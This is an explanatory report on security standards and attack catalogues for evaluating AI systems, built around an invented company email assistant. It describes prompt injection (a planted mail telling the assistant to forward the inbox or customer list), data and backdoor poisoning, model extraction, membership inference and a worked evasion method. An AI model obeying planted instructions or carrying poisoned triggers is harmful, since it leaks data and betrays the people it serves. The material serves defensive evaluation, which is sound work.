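# Standards and threat frameworks for evaluating the cybersecurity of AI systems

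## What a security evaluation is, and what changes when the target is an AI system

A security evaluation examines how well a system resists people who want to misuse it, steal from it or break it. Evaluators have examined operating systems, payment terminals and smart cards this way for decades. They rely on standards, which set out what an organisation or product must have in place, and on catalogues of attacks, which describe what adversaries do. Both now exist for AI systems.

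This report covers how well AI systems resist attack. It does not cover how well they attack others, or harm that involves no adversary. An AI system that misreads a contract because it reads poorly has a quality problem, but if somebody worded the contract to cause the misreading, it has a security problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. US federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) for the same technologies since an executive order of 29 September 2026 (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). This report uses "AI" throughout.

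The example from here on is an invented company assistant. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. The assistant reads an employee's incoming mail and the company's shared documents, answers questions about them, sends messages in the employee's name and queries the customer database. The company licenses the model from an outside developer and has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on some of the company's old correspondence. The company grants each permission because the assistant would be of little use without it. With these permissions, the assistant takes in text from strangers and sends out messages and database queries.

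### The basic vocabulary

An asset is anything worth protecting, here the customer database. A threat is a potential cause of harm to an asset, such as a competitor who wants the customer list. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. For example, the assistant can query every record in the database, although each employee needs only a few accounts. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same weakness carries a high risk in a private bank and a low one in a firm that publishes its customer list on its website. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a risk, such as limiting the assistant's database rights to those of the employee using it.

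Most of this vocabulary is older than AI. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, takes several of its definitions from a general information-security standard. It calls any safeguard a "measure" and keeps "control" for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time. Here, "control" means any safeguard, as it commonly does.

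Security practitioners classify harm by the property that an attack damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, and the assistant breaches it when it emails a customer's file to a stranger. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete, and an attacker damages it by getting the assistant to overwrite a supplier's bank details. Availability means that authorised people can reach and use the system when they need it, and an attacker damages it by flooding the inbox with enormous documents that keep the assistant busy all morning.

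A single attack can affect more than one security property. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven kinds of impact on AI systems and links six of them to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a model's input. The six include leaked internal data, corrupted internal data and compromise of the whole system. An evaluator who checks only whether an email with planted instructions could leak data will miss much of the harm it could do.

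### Auditing, checking and attacking

The term "security evaluation" refers to at least three activities, so a buyer who sees it on a certificate should find out which one took place.

In an audit, the auditor examines the organisation, asking who approves changes to the assistant, whether anyone keeps a list of the models in use, and whether staff know whom to call when something goes wrong. The evidence comes from documents and interviews. The argument for auditing these practices is that good ones carry over from one product to the next, but an auditor can finish without examining the product itself.

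To check a product against requirements, an evaluator goes through a list and looks for evidence that the product meets each one. For example, the evaluator might check whether an assistant logs every message it sends and asks for confirmation before it writes to an outside address. Two competent evaluators should reach much the same answer, and the developer knows in advance what they will look for. The weakness is that evaluators don't look for dangers missing from the list.

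The evaluator can also attack the system. This is the only one of these activities that can reveal a problem nobody expected. It is also the hardest to interpret when it finds nothing, because the system may be strong or the tester may have been tired, unimaginative or out of time.

The results can contradict each other. Suppose the company reviews the assistant's permissions every quarter and keeps minutes of the meeting, so it passes the audit. A filter scans incoming mail for suspicious instructions, as required, so the assistant passes the product check too. Then a tester writes the instruction in Portuguese, the filter lets it through, and the assistant sends out the customer list. The audit and the product check were both done correctly, but neither tested whether an attack would succeed. CEN-CENELEC's draft covers all three approaches, with management systems in an annex of recommendations,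 requirements in the main clauses, and red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers) in a clause on verification.

### The parts of an AI system

The model is only one component of an AI system, and often another component is the one that fails. Kiribuchi and colleagues divide a typical system into a training environment, where the model learns, and an operation environment, where it runs, with data flowing between them.

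The training side includes the training data, from which the model learned, and the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The outside developer collected most of the company assistant's training data, and the company will probably never see that part. The company is itself responsible for the fine-tuning data, which is its old correspondence.

The model receives a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and what it must not do. It also receives retrieved documents, here emails and shared files, which the surrounding software looks up and adds to the input so that the model can use them in its answer. The model acts through functions called tools, in this case for sending messages and querying a database. All of this runs on the hosting software, which consists of servers, accounts, networks,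 and the code that loads the weights and passes text to and from the model.

An evaluator should ask who can write to each part of the system. Hardly anyone can alter the system prompt, but anyone with the company's email address can alter the set of retrieved documents by sending an email. The two environments are also not fully separate, because many operators periodically fine-tune their models on data from daily use, a practice that Kiribuchi and colleagues include in their description of a typical system. If the company does this, a stranger's email becomes part of the data for the next round of fine-tuning.

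Kiribuchi and colleagues and the European draft both leave conventional security, including that of the hosting software, to other documents and assume that somebody has taken care of it. That is a reasonable way to divide the writing, but an attacker who steals an administrator's password can compromise an AI system without any AI-specific technique.

### The attack classes

An attack class is a family of attacks with the same aim and point of entry. Seven of them come up again and again.

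| Attack class | What the attacker does | Against the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Crafts or chooses an input that the model gets wrong, often by a very small change | Rewords a phishing mail until the assistant describes it as harmless |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data from which the model learns | Sends doctored mails in the hope that the next fine-tuning run will include them |
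| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model itself: its weights, its architecture, its training process or a ready-made component | Publishes a free model component with a hidden trigger, which the company then installs |
| Model extraction | Queries the model many times and uses the answers to copy it | Runs thousands of scripted questions through an employee's account and trains an imitation |
| Membership inference | Works out from the model's outputs whether a particular record was in the training data | Finds out whether a certain customer's complaint was among the fine-tuning mails |
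| Direct prompt injection | Gives the model instructions that turn it away from its intended use | Types a request that talks the assistant past its limits and into listing salaries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the system will read later | Sends a mail whose text tells the assistant to forward the inbox |

Evasion attacks have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Membership inference is less intuitive, because the attacker never sees the training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues explain that the attacker first trains "shadow models" to imitate the target, knowing which records were used to train them and which were left out. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the shadow models' responses to these two groups of records, and applies it to the target's responses to infer whether a record was in the target's training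 data.

Indirect prompt injection is probably the worst of the seven for the company assistant, because the attacker needs no account or technical access. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes a version that spreads by itself, in which a planted email instructs the model to send a malicious message to all of the user's contacts.

The classes can overlap. The CEN-CENELEC draft counts the poisoning of retrieved data as data poisoning, so a planted document with hidden instructions fits both the poisoning and injection classes. A workable rule is to call it poisoning if the document contains false facts and injection if it contains commands. The draft also uses "model extraction" for model theft of any kind, including copying a weights file from a server, whereas Kiribuchi and colleagues keep the term for attackers who can only query the model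 and study its answers. The narrower sense is more useful to an evaluator because the two kinds of theft require largely different defences. Access control protects the file, while defending against repeated querying requires the operator to give less detailed answers and monitor query patterns.

### Why patching and retesting falls short

In conventional software, the response to a successful attack is fairly simple. The developer fixes the faulty code and ships a patch, and the tester repeats the attack to confirm that it now fails before closing the issue. They often keep the attack as an automated test to prevent the fault from returning.

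A learned model's behaviour comes from a great many weights that training set together, so there are no faulty lines of code to find. Nobody can point to the weights that make the assistant follow a stranger's instruction. The developer can train the model further on examples of the attack, and it will then usually withstand those examples, but only more testing can show whether it withstands the same request in other words. Poisoning is even harder to fix, because the developer may have to trace the bad records and train the model again.

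Retesting is weaker evidence too, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose a malicious mail has a one in twenty chance of succeeding on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. After a patch that did nothing, the attack would still fail in all twenty of twenty reruns about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The attacker can easily send the mail again. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop of May 2026 with more than 400 participants found that variable outputs also make incidents hard to reproduce, and that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection entirely. Such monitoring could plausibly miss the attack on the company assistant, which would send the stolen list from a valid account over a permitted connection.

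Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. Web developers have long dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a form. They can reliably prevent it by having the program send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model, however, takes in the system prompt, the employee's question and the stranger's mail as one sequence. Developers can put markers around the mail and train the model to give the system prompt precedence. This helps, but how well it works again depends on learned behaviour.

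A theoretical argument points the same way. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extends the reasoning of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of mathematical rules can derive every true mathematical statement, to guardrails, the filters and rules meant to keep a model from harmful behaviour. He concludes that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST, where he works, presented the proof in June 2026 as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. The advice seems sound, but the theorem supports only part of it. It implies that some prompt will get through, but not whether an attacker would need ten minutes or ten years to find it, which is most of what an evaluator needs to know.

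Patching still works on the code around the model, which is ordinary software. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send email to outside addresses, no wording in an incoming email can restore it, and a tester can confirm the change with conventional tests. This is one reason evaluators spend so much time on permissions and tools, and why finding that the model resisted the attacks is weaker than finding that the assistant has no means of doing what the attacker wants.

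### Duties without attackers, attackers without duties

Standards set requirements for developers and operators, but they usually contain little about likely attackers. Kiribuchi and colleagues reviewed guidelines on risk management and secure development for AI and found that specific attack methods generally fall outside their scope. For example, a company can be in breach of a requirement to protect the assistant against manipulated input, but that requirement doesn't specify which emails a tester should write to check the protection.

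Catalogues have the opposite gap. They describe the mail in detail but don't require anyone to act on it. Vassilev and colleagues state that their document creates no legal requirement, and they don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too heavily on the application. This is reasonable, since a company could tolerate a higher success rate for attacks on a tool that summarises newsletters than on one that can move money. New editions add attackers but don't close the gap. The draft successor that NIST (2026) announced in November concentrates on agents, which are systems like the company assistant that act through tools.

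An evaluator who has both a standard and an attack catalogue must still work out which attacks each requirement is meant to stop and how much attacker success counts as a breach. CEN-CENELEC's draft does part of this work by arranging its measures by attack class, but most standards leave it to the evaluator.

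## What the international and national standards require

Some security standards set requirements for an organisation, some for an AI product, and some for the machines the product runs on. Others only give advice. An evaluator should find out which kind the customer has in mind before collecting evidence, because a standard about a company's routines can't support a finding about its model.

Whether a clause is binding depends on its verb as much as on the type of document. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation or product must meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation, which is optional.

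### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 27001, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for an information security management system. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to identify its security risks, decide what to do about them and later check whether it did so. The organisation chooses the scope, which may be the whole company or a single department, and selects controls to suit its risks. An auditor from an outside certification body then examines the system. The certificate confirms that the organisation had a working management system within the stated scope at the time of the audit.

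ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Pötsch (2024) points out in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (the abbreviations stand for the two kinds of management system) that the standards share a structure, so a company that already runs one system can add the other with little effort. The AI standard also covers matters beyond security, such as transparency and the effects of AI on people. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would attest that the company with the email assistant has made somebody responsible for the assistant and repeatedly assesses the assistant's risks and its effects on employees and customers.

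Neither certificate is strong evidence that a model resists attack, because an auditor can approve the prompt injection entry in the company's risk register without sending the assistant a malicious email. The certificate also remains valid if the outside developer later replaces the model with a version that follows planted instructions more readily. If the certificate belongs to the developer, its scope may cover the developer's offices and servers but not the model, so a buyer should read the scope statement.

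The certificates have some value, since organisations have used ISO/IEC 27001 for years against threats such as an attacker with a stolen administrator's password. Pötsch's comparison gives some idea of how well such conventional measures cover AI systems. Pötsch compared the Grundschutz, a detailed catalogue of security modules from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with the EU cybersecurity agency's description of AI infrastructure. The existing modules on backups, cloud use, outsourcing and general software could be reused for AI systems, but Pötsch had to propose four new ones, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. The comparison was done on paper, so it shows which subjects the catalogue lacked but not whether the new modules would stop an attack.

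### Guidance on AI threats

ISO/IEC 27090 starts from attacks rather than management. It covers security threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. An evaluator can use the consequences to decide what to look for after a successful attack, and the detection methods to design tests. To test detection of data poisoning, for example, the evaluator could add doctored emails to a copy of the company's old correspondence and see whether the screening finds them before the next fine-tuning run.

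But the document is guidance, as its title states, so a company can't fail it. An evaluator can hold a company to one of the document's mitigations only if a contract, a law or another standard requires it.

The standard was also unfinished as of the most recent account. Work began in 2022, and the British standards body released a draft for comment in April 2025, according to BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity* (2025). In 2026 ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a consultant's blog post, reported that the standard had reached final draft, the last stage before publication, and expressed hope that it would be published within the year. Anyone who cites it in an evaluation should therefore give the version and date.

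ISO27001security criticises the draft for focusing narrowly on deliberate attacks, with little coverage of bugs, design flaws and power failures. That limit is mostly sensible for a security evaluation. The blog's complaint that the draft covers insider threats too briefly is more serious, because insiders can be deliberate attackers too. An employee with access to the fine-tuning data can poison it without the techniques an outsider would need.

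### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has written requirements that apply to AI systems themselves as well as to the people who build and run them. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually cited as EN 304 223, contains 13 principles covering five phases of a system's life. The principles are divided into 72 numbered provisions, 49 of which contain "shall" and 23 only "should". Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* also reported 72 provisions in the technical specification that preceded the standard.

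| Phase | Principles | "Shall" / only "should" | One provision, applied to the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 Staff awareness; 2 design for security; 3 threats and risks; 4 human responsibility | 18 / 8 | The company grants the assistant only the permissions that its functions require |
| Development | 5 Assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing | 22 / 9 | The company re-runs evaluations on the licensed model before using it |
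| Deployment | 10 Communication with users | 4 / 1 | The company tells employees how it uses and stores their data |
| Maintenance | 11 Updates; 12 monitoring | 3 / 5 | The company logs what the assistant and its users do |
| End of life | 13 Disposal | 2 / 0 | The company securely deletes the relevant data and settings when it retires the assistant |

The standard builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI security and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by the trade association techUK. ETSI then submitted it to the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026) and adopted it on 8 December 2025. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards.

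Each provision names the party that has to act. A "developer" creates or adapts a model or system, a "system operator" builds it into an organisation's infrastructure or maintains it, and a "data custodian" controls permissions for the data. The company with the assistant is all three, because it fine-tuned the model, runs the assistant and decides which documents it can read. An evaluator has to judge the company in each role and get evidence about the rest from the outside developer. That evidence can be hard to get, because the developer has to document the system's design but the standard only recommends that it share the documents with operators.

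### Which provisions can an evaluator pass or fail?

An evaluation criterion is a statement that an evaluator can judge met or not met, together with the evidence that decides it. Some of ETSI's provisions nearly meet this definition as written, while others are far from meeting it.

The clearest requirement is that developers have to "release cryptographic hashes for model components that are made available to other stakeholders". A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice changing even a single bit of the file produces a different string. The evaluator computes the hash of the component that the company received and compares it with the published one, which leaves little room for two evaluators to disagree about the result.

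A matching hash shows only that nobody altered the component after the developer published the hash. If an attacker planted a hidden trigger before release, the hash would still match. If the company only uses the model through the developer's servers, it has no file to check.

The provision on permissions takes more judgement. Developers and operators must make sure that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality" and that somebody has assessed their risks. The evaluator can list the assistant's permissions, match each to a function and withdraw any that seem unnecessary to see what stops working. The company assistant fails because it can query every customer record. The sales director might reply that it needs this access because one of its functions is to find unexpected links between customers. The evaluator then needs a written list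 of functions, preferably one that the company drew up before the dispute.

The provision closest to the purpose of a security evaluation requires systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, but the provision doesn't specify which attacks a system has to withstand, how much effort the attacker makes or how often an attack may succeed. On a strict reading, the assistant would fail if even one malicious email in a million succeeded. If Vassilev is right that no fixed set of guardrails stops every adversarial prompt, no assistant that depends on such guardrails could pass. ETSI can hardly have meant this, since it accepts in another provision that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls. On a loose reading, a design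 document with a page on input filters would satisfy the provision.

An evaluator can still make the provision testable. For example, they could choose 200 malicious emails from a published catalogue, send each one ten times, and fail the assistant if it sends customer data outside the company even once. But the evaluator would have chosen the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark. A second evaluator who used other emails and a more lenient pass mark could reach the opposite verdict under the same provision.

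A separate provision requires developers to make sure that every model and system they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". This is easy to check, because the developer either has a record of the tests or doesn't. It is also easy to satisfy, since a developer who tried ten old attacks in one afternoon would meet the wording even if nine of them succeeded.

Elsewhere, the ETSI standard only recommends practices that an evaluator would most like it to require. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could conform without ever reading them. The standard also recommends, but does not require, that companies use independent security testers who know AI systems and that developers retest after a major update. Retesting matters a great deal for a learned model because its behaviour can change with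 every round of training.

The ETSI standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection by name. The examples in the threat modelling provision are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs). An evaluator can fairly count an email containing planted instructions as an adversarial attack under ETSI's definition, but a company that models only the named examples will probably overlook it.

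### Guidance and conformity checks around the baseline

ETSI has written or planned accompanying documents that could fill in much of what the provisions leave open. According to ETSI, the examples in the implementation guide, TR 104 128, include a customer-service chatbot, a hospital's chatbot for health advice and appointments, and a fraud-detection system. The example closest to the company assistant is a law firm that combines an openly available language model with its confidential casework. The guide can show how to read a provision sensibly in such a setting, but it isn't binding even on a company that claims conformity, because the standard cites it only as helpful reading.

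Evaluators most need TS 104 216, which covers conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, refers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026 techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development, and no later report of its publication has turned up. Until it is published, each evaluator has to decide what evidence satisfies the "withstand" requirement, so a claim of conformity with EN 304 223 depends heavily on who made it and how.

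ETSI has also announced a technical report, TR 104 159, which will apply the principles to generative AI and set more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so only part of the report is likely to concern attacks on the system itself, such as prompt injection.

### Requirements for the computers underneath

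In June 2026, ETSI published a separate specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that host AI applications in data centres and in smaller installations near users.

Many of the ETSI specification's requirements are of a kind that evaluators have checked for decades. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the specification prohibits remote access to accounts with full control of a machine and requires support for secure boot, which checks at start-up that nobody has altered the system's components. An evaluator can test the remote access rule by trying to log in to such an account remotely. Other requirements apply old ideas to AI hardware, such as the requirement that customers who share a graphics processor should not be able to reach one another's work.

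The specification also provides for a "bill of materials" for models, a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. An investigator might use it to trace a poisoned component to its source, which could partly make up for the limits of a hash. The requirement to detect attacks on a running model raises the same difficulty as ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks. Some detection is easy to demonstrate, but how much is enough depends on which attacks the tester tries.

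NIST's draft SP 800-239 covers similar ground, analysing the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that the draft divides responsibility among the operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, though most of the measures fall to the operator. The comment period ran until 25 September 2026. The company in the example would usually ask its cloud provider for evidence rather than evaluate any of this itself, and the evaluator would have to judge whether that evidence covers the servers on which the assistant runs.

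### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped under the functions Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI. The preliminary draft, dated December 2025, adds considerations to the framework's outcomes under the headings Secure, Defend and Thwart.

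Only Secure, which covers protecting AI systems and the data and supply chains they depend on, directly concerns how well the company assistant resists attack. Defend covers using AI to protect an organisation, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. A company could work on the profile for months, for instance by training its staff to recognise AI-written phishing emails, without making its assistant any safer.

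The profile is intended for organisations to use in security assessments, but it gives an evaluator few firm criteria. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, notes that the profile contains recommended considerations instead of requirements. One is that the relevant teams understand which business results rely on AI and can respond when it makes errors. An evaluator who interviews the teams will probably recognise those that clearly fall short, but two evaluators could easily disagree about a mediocre team.

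The preliminary draft, which received more than 1,400 comments, gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). The next draft may be looser still, because NIST says in its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April meeting, that it prefers to drop the priorities. It argues that a hospital and a shop have different needs, that a company using several profiles could end up with conflicting priorities, and that today's ranking may soon be out of date. A security team might also struggle to get money for an outcome that is critical to it but has the lowest priority. These are good reasons in a document for everybody, but without the priorities, an evaluator with two weeks and a long list of outcomes would have no ready-made guide to where to begin.

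The essay also discusses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses wherever NIST found nothing specific to AI. NIST gives encryption as an example, because encrypting stored model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters objected that the phrase was ambiguous and could hide places where AI does change the risk. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which means only that NIST found nothing to add.

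NIST's proposed definition of the new phrase claims more than the phrase itself does. It still describes the existing security programme's activities as sufficient for AI systems, within the context of acceptable risk. NIST had considered a definition that would have directed organisations to make sure ordinary safeguards cover the AI components, their connections to other systems, and the channels through which they produce output and act. For the company assistant, those channels are outgoing mail and database queries, through which a stolen customer list would leave. An evaluator should check these channels whichever definition NIST adopts.

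NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published that August, still described the January discussions as input to the next draft, so the December 2025 draft was then the latest available.

### Control overlays

NIST's second project, a set of control overlays for AI systems, is more specific than the first and further from completion. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and adjusts them to one kind of system or use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls with supplementary guidance. A general control might limit every account to the access its user needs. An overlay for agents could add, for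 example, that an assistant acting for an employee gets no more database access than the employee has, a requirement an evaluator could test in an hour.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
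- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The company assistant belongs under the first and third use cases, since it answers questions with a language model, sends messages and queries a database. DHInsights gives company copilots as an example of single-agent systems. Predictive AI includes systems that screen job applicants or decide on credit. The outside developer falls under the last use case. An evaluator will therefore need to combine overlays, and it is not yet clear what happens when two of them adjust the same control differently. The overlays also assume that an organisation already has basic security controls, so they won't replace a conventional security review.

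As of 20 October 2026, the newest text on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January, which NIST circulated for discussion before a first public draft. The October update changed the project's name to match the new federal term for AI. For an assistant like the company's, the page had a use case and a concept paper from August 2025 but no draft controls. NIST intends the overlays to draw on its own catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues. Most standards now leave evaluators to work out which controls address which attacks. If the finished overlays link individual controls to individual attacks, evaluators will have less of this matching to do.

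### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

All of these documents are voluntary unless a law, contract or purchasing rule makes them binding. The clearest example is SP 800-53, which, according to Mondaq, US federal contractors have to implement under the government's procurement regulations and under FedRAMP, its approval programme for cloud services. The AI overlays could become compulsory in the same way, though nothing on the project's page makes them so. EN 304 223 can reach outside providers through contracts, because it recommends that companies make sure the providers they work with follow it too.

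In Europe, the EU's AI Act may add further pressure. ETSI presents EN 304 223 as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards that will underpin the Act, including the draft prEN 18282. The value of a management-system certificate under the Act is also uncertain. Pötsch reports that Nolte, Rateike and Finck found that the Act's article on cybersecurity leaves open whether some of its requirements make organisational measures mandatory. Soler Garrido and colleagues, whom Pötsch also cites, regard ISO/IEC 27001 as a basis for meeting that article but find that current standards put too little emphasis on risks specific to AI.

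| Standard | Object judged | Kind of evidence | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's management of information security | Policies, risk records, interviews; certificate from an outside auditor | Voluntary; customers can require it by contract |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Policies, risk and impact assessments, interviews; certificate from an outside auditor | Voluntary; customers can require it by contract |
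| ISO/IEC 27090 (final draft in 2026) | None; it gives advice on threats to AI systems | None required; an evaluator can derive tests from it | Voluntary guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | An AI system and the parties that develop, run and supply data for it | Documents, logs, file hashes, permission checks, test reports | Voluntary; contracts can make it binding |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | The computing platform that hosts AI applications | Configuration checks and technical tests | Voluntary; contracts can make it binding |
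| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | An organisation's cybersecurity programme | Interviews and records set against desired outcomes | Voluntary for most organisations |
| NIST control overlays (outline for predictive AI only) | A particular kind of AI system, or its developer | Configuration, records and tests for each control | Not yet in force; SP 800-53 itself binds US federal contractors |

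## Catalogues of attacks from NIST, MITRE and OWASP

Evaluators can test an AI system against attacks from published catalogues instead of inventing their own. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and can do. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, breaks attacks down into the steps an attacker takes. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation, ranks the risks developers should deal with first. A malicious email to a company's AI assistant therefore appears in a different form in each catalogue.

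### NIST's five axes

The NIST catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. It classifies attacks along five axes, which the table applies to two emails that a stranger might send to the company. One email contains an instruction to forward the customer list. The other email, which the stranger hopes the company will use for fine-tuning, contains false statements about a supplier.

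| Axis | Email with an instruction | Email with false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Generative | Generative |
| Stage of the life cycle | Deployment | Training |
| Attacker's goal | Privacy: obtain the customer list | Integrity: make the assistant give wrong answers |
| Attacker's capabilities and access | Can put an email in the inbox | Can put an email in the inbox, from which the company takes training data |
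| Attacker's knowledge | Guesses that an assistant reads the mail | Guesses that the company trains the assistant on its mail |

Both emails arrive in the same inbox, but an evaluator has to test them differently. To test the email with the instruction, the evaluator only has to send it and watch what the assistant does. To test the one with the false statements, the evaluator has to fine-tune one copy of the model with that email and another without it, then compare their answers about the supplier.

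The type of system largely determines which attacks apply. Predictive AI assigns a label, score or forecast to its input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces new content such as text or images. Vassilev and colleagues' index contains 23 identification numbers for attacks, with 15 under predictive AI and 13 under generative AI. Only five appear under both: data poisoning, backdoor poisoning (which plants a hidden trigger), targeted poisoning, membership inference, and poisoning of a model in its supply chain.

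Within each half, the index groups most attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be to damage availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to produce something its developer has prohibited. Supply-chain attacks have their own group. Some attacks, such as data poisoning, appear in several groups.

The split between predictive and generative AI works less well for a system that does both. The index lists evasion and model extraction only under predictive AI. The company assistant is generative, but it also has to tell phishing mails from harmless ones, and a competitor could train an imitation on its answers. An evaluator who read only the generative half of the index could miss both attacks.

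### Evasion as a search problem

Evasion has a simple mathematical form. Let x be an input, such as a picture, and f(x) the label that the model gives it. The attacker looks for a change d that satisfies two conditions:

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

The first condition requires the change to be no larger than e, and the second requires the changed input to get a different label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label t, so the second condition becomes f(x + d) = t. Size can mean the largest change to any one pixel, or a total over all pixels, and the choice affects which changes count as small.

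A toy classifier shows how a change that nobody would notice can alter a picture's label. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. One picture has a total of 1.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.02 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights by that amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign.

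The attack in this example is what researchers call a white-box attack, because the attacker knew the weights. Real image classifiers are far more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate how strongly and in which direction each pixel affects the result. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little, recalculates and repeats.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The two conditions stay the same, but the search takes more work. If the system returns a score, the attacker can change one pixel at a time and see how the score changes. This takes about 10,000 queries for a single estimate on the toy picture. Changing many pixels at random in each query can give a rougher estimate with fewer queries. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture the system already mislabels and gradually move it towards the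 original while the label stays wrong. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real one. This often works because changes that fool one model tend to fool others.

An evaluator should therefore be careful with a black-box test that finds nothing. Even if 500 queries don't find a suitable d, an attacker with 50,000 queries or the stolen weights may find one. A white-box test that finds nothing is usually stronger evidence that no suitable d exists, although a poor search method can miss one there too. The company can't run a white-box test on a model it reaches only through the outside developer's servers, so it would have to rely on the developer's results.

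Text needs a different version of the formula, because a word can't be changed by adding a number such as 0.02. The evaluator instead defines a set of permitted edits, such as any rewording of a phishing email that keeps its link and its request for a password, then searches for a permitted rewording that the assistant labels as harmless. Keeping the changes small matters less than in research on images, because a criminal doesn't mind if the new email looks nothing like the old one, provided an employee clicks on the link.

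The second condition also does not work when the output is free text, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. A different output therefore does not show that an attack succeeded. The evaluator has to define a successful attack, such as one that sends customer data outside the company, and check for that.

### NIST's editions from 2019 to 2026

NIST (2019) published a first draft of this taxonomy in October 2019 and replaced it with a new draft on 8 March 2023. The new draft became the 2023 edition, and the current edition followed in March 2025. According to a comparison by Adversa AI, a security vendor, the 2025 edition gives explicit guidance on supply chains, agents and the use of generative AI inside companies.

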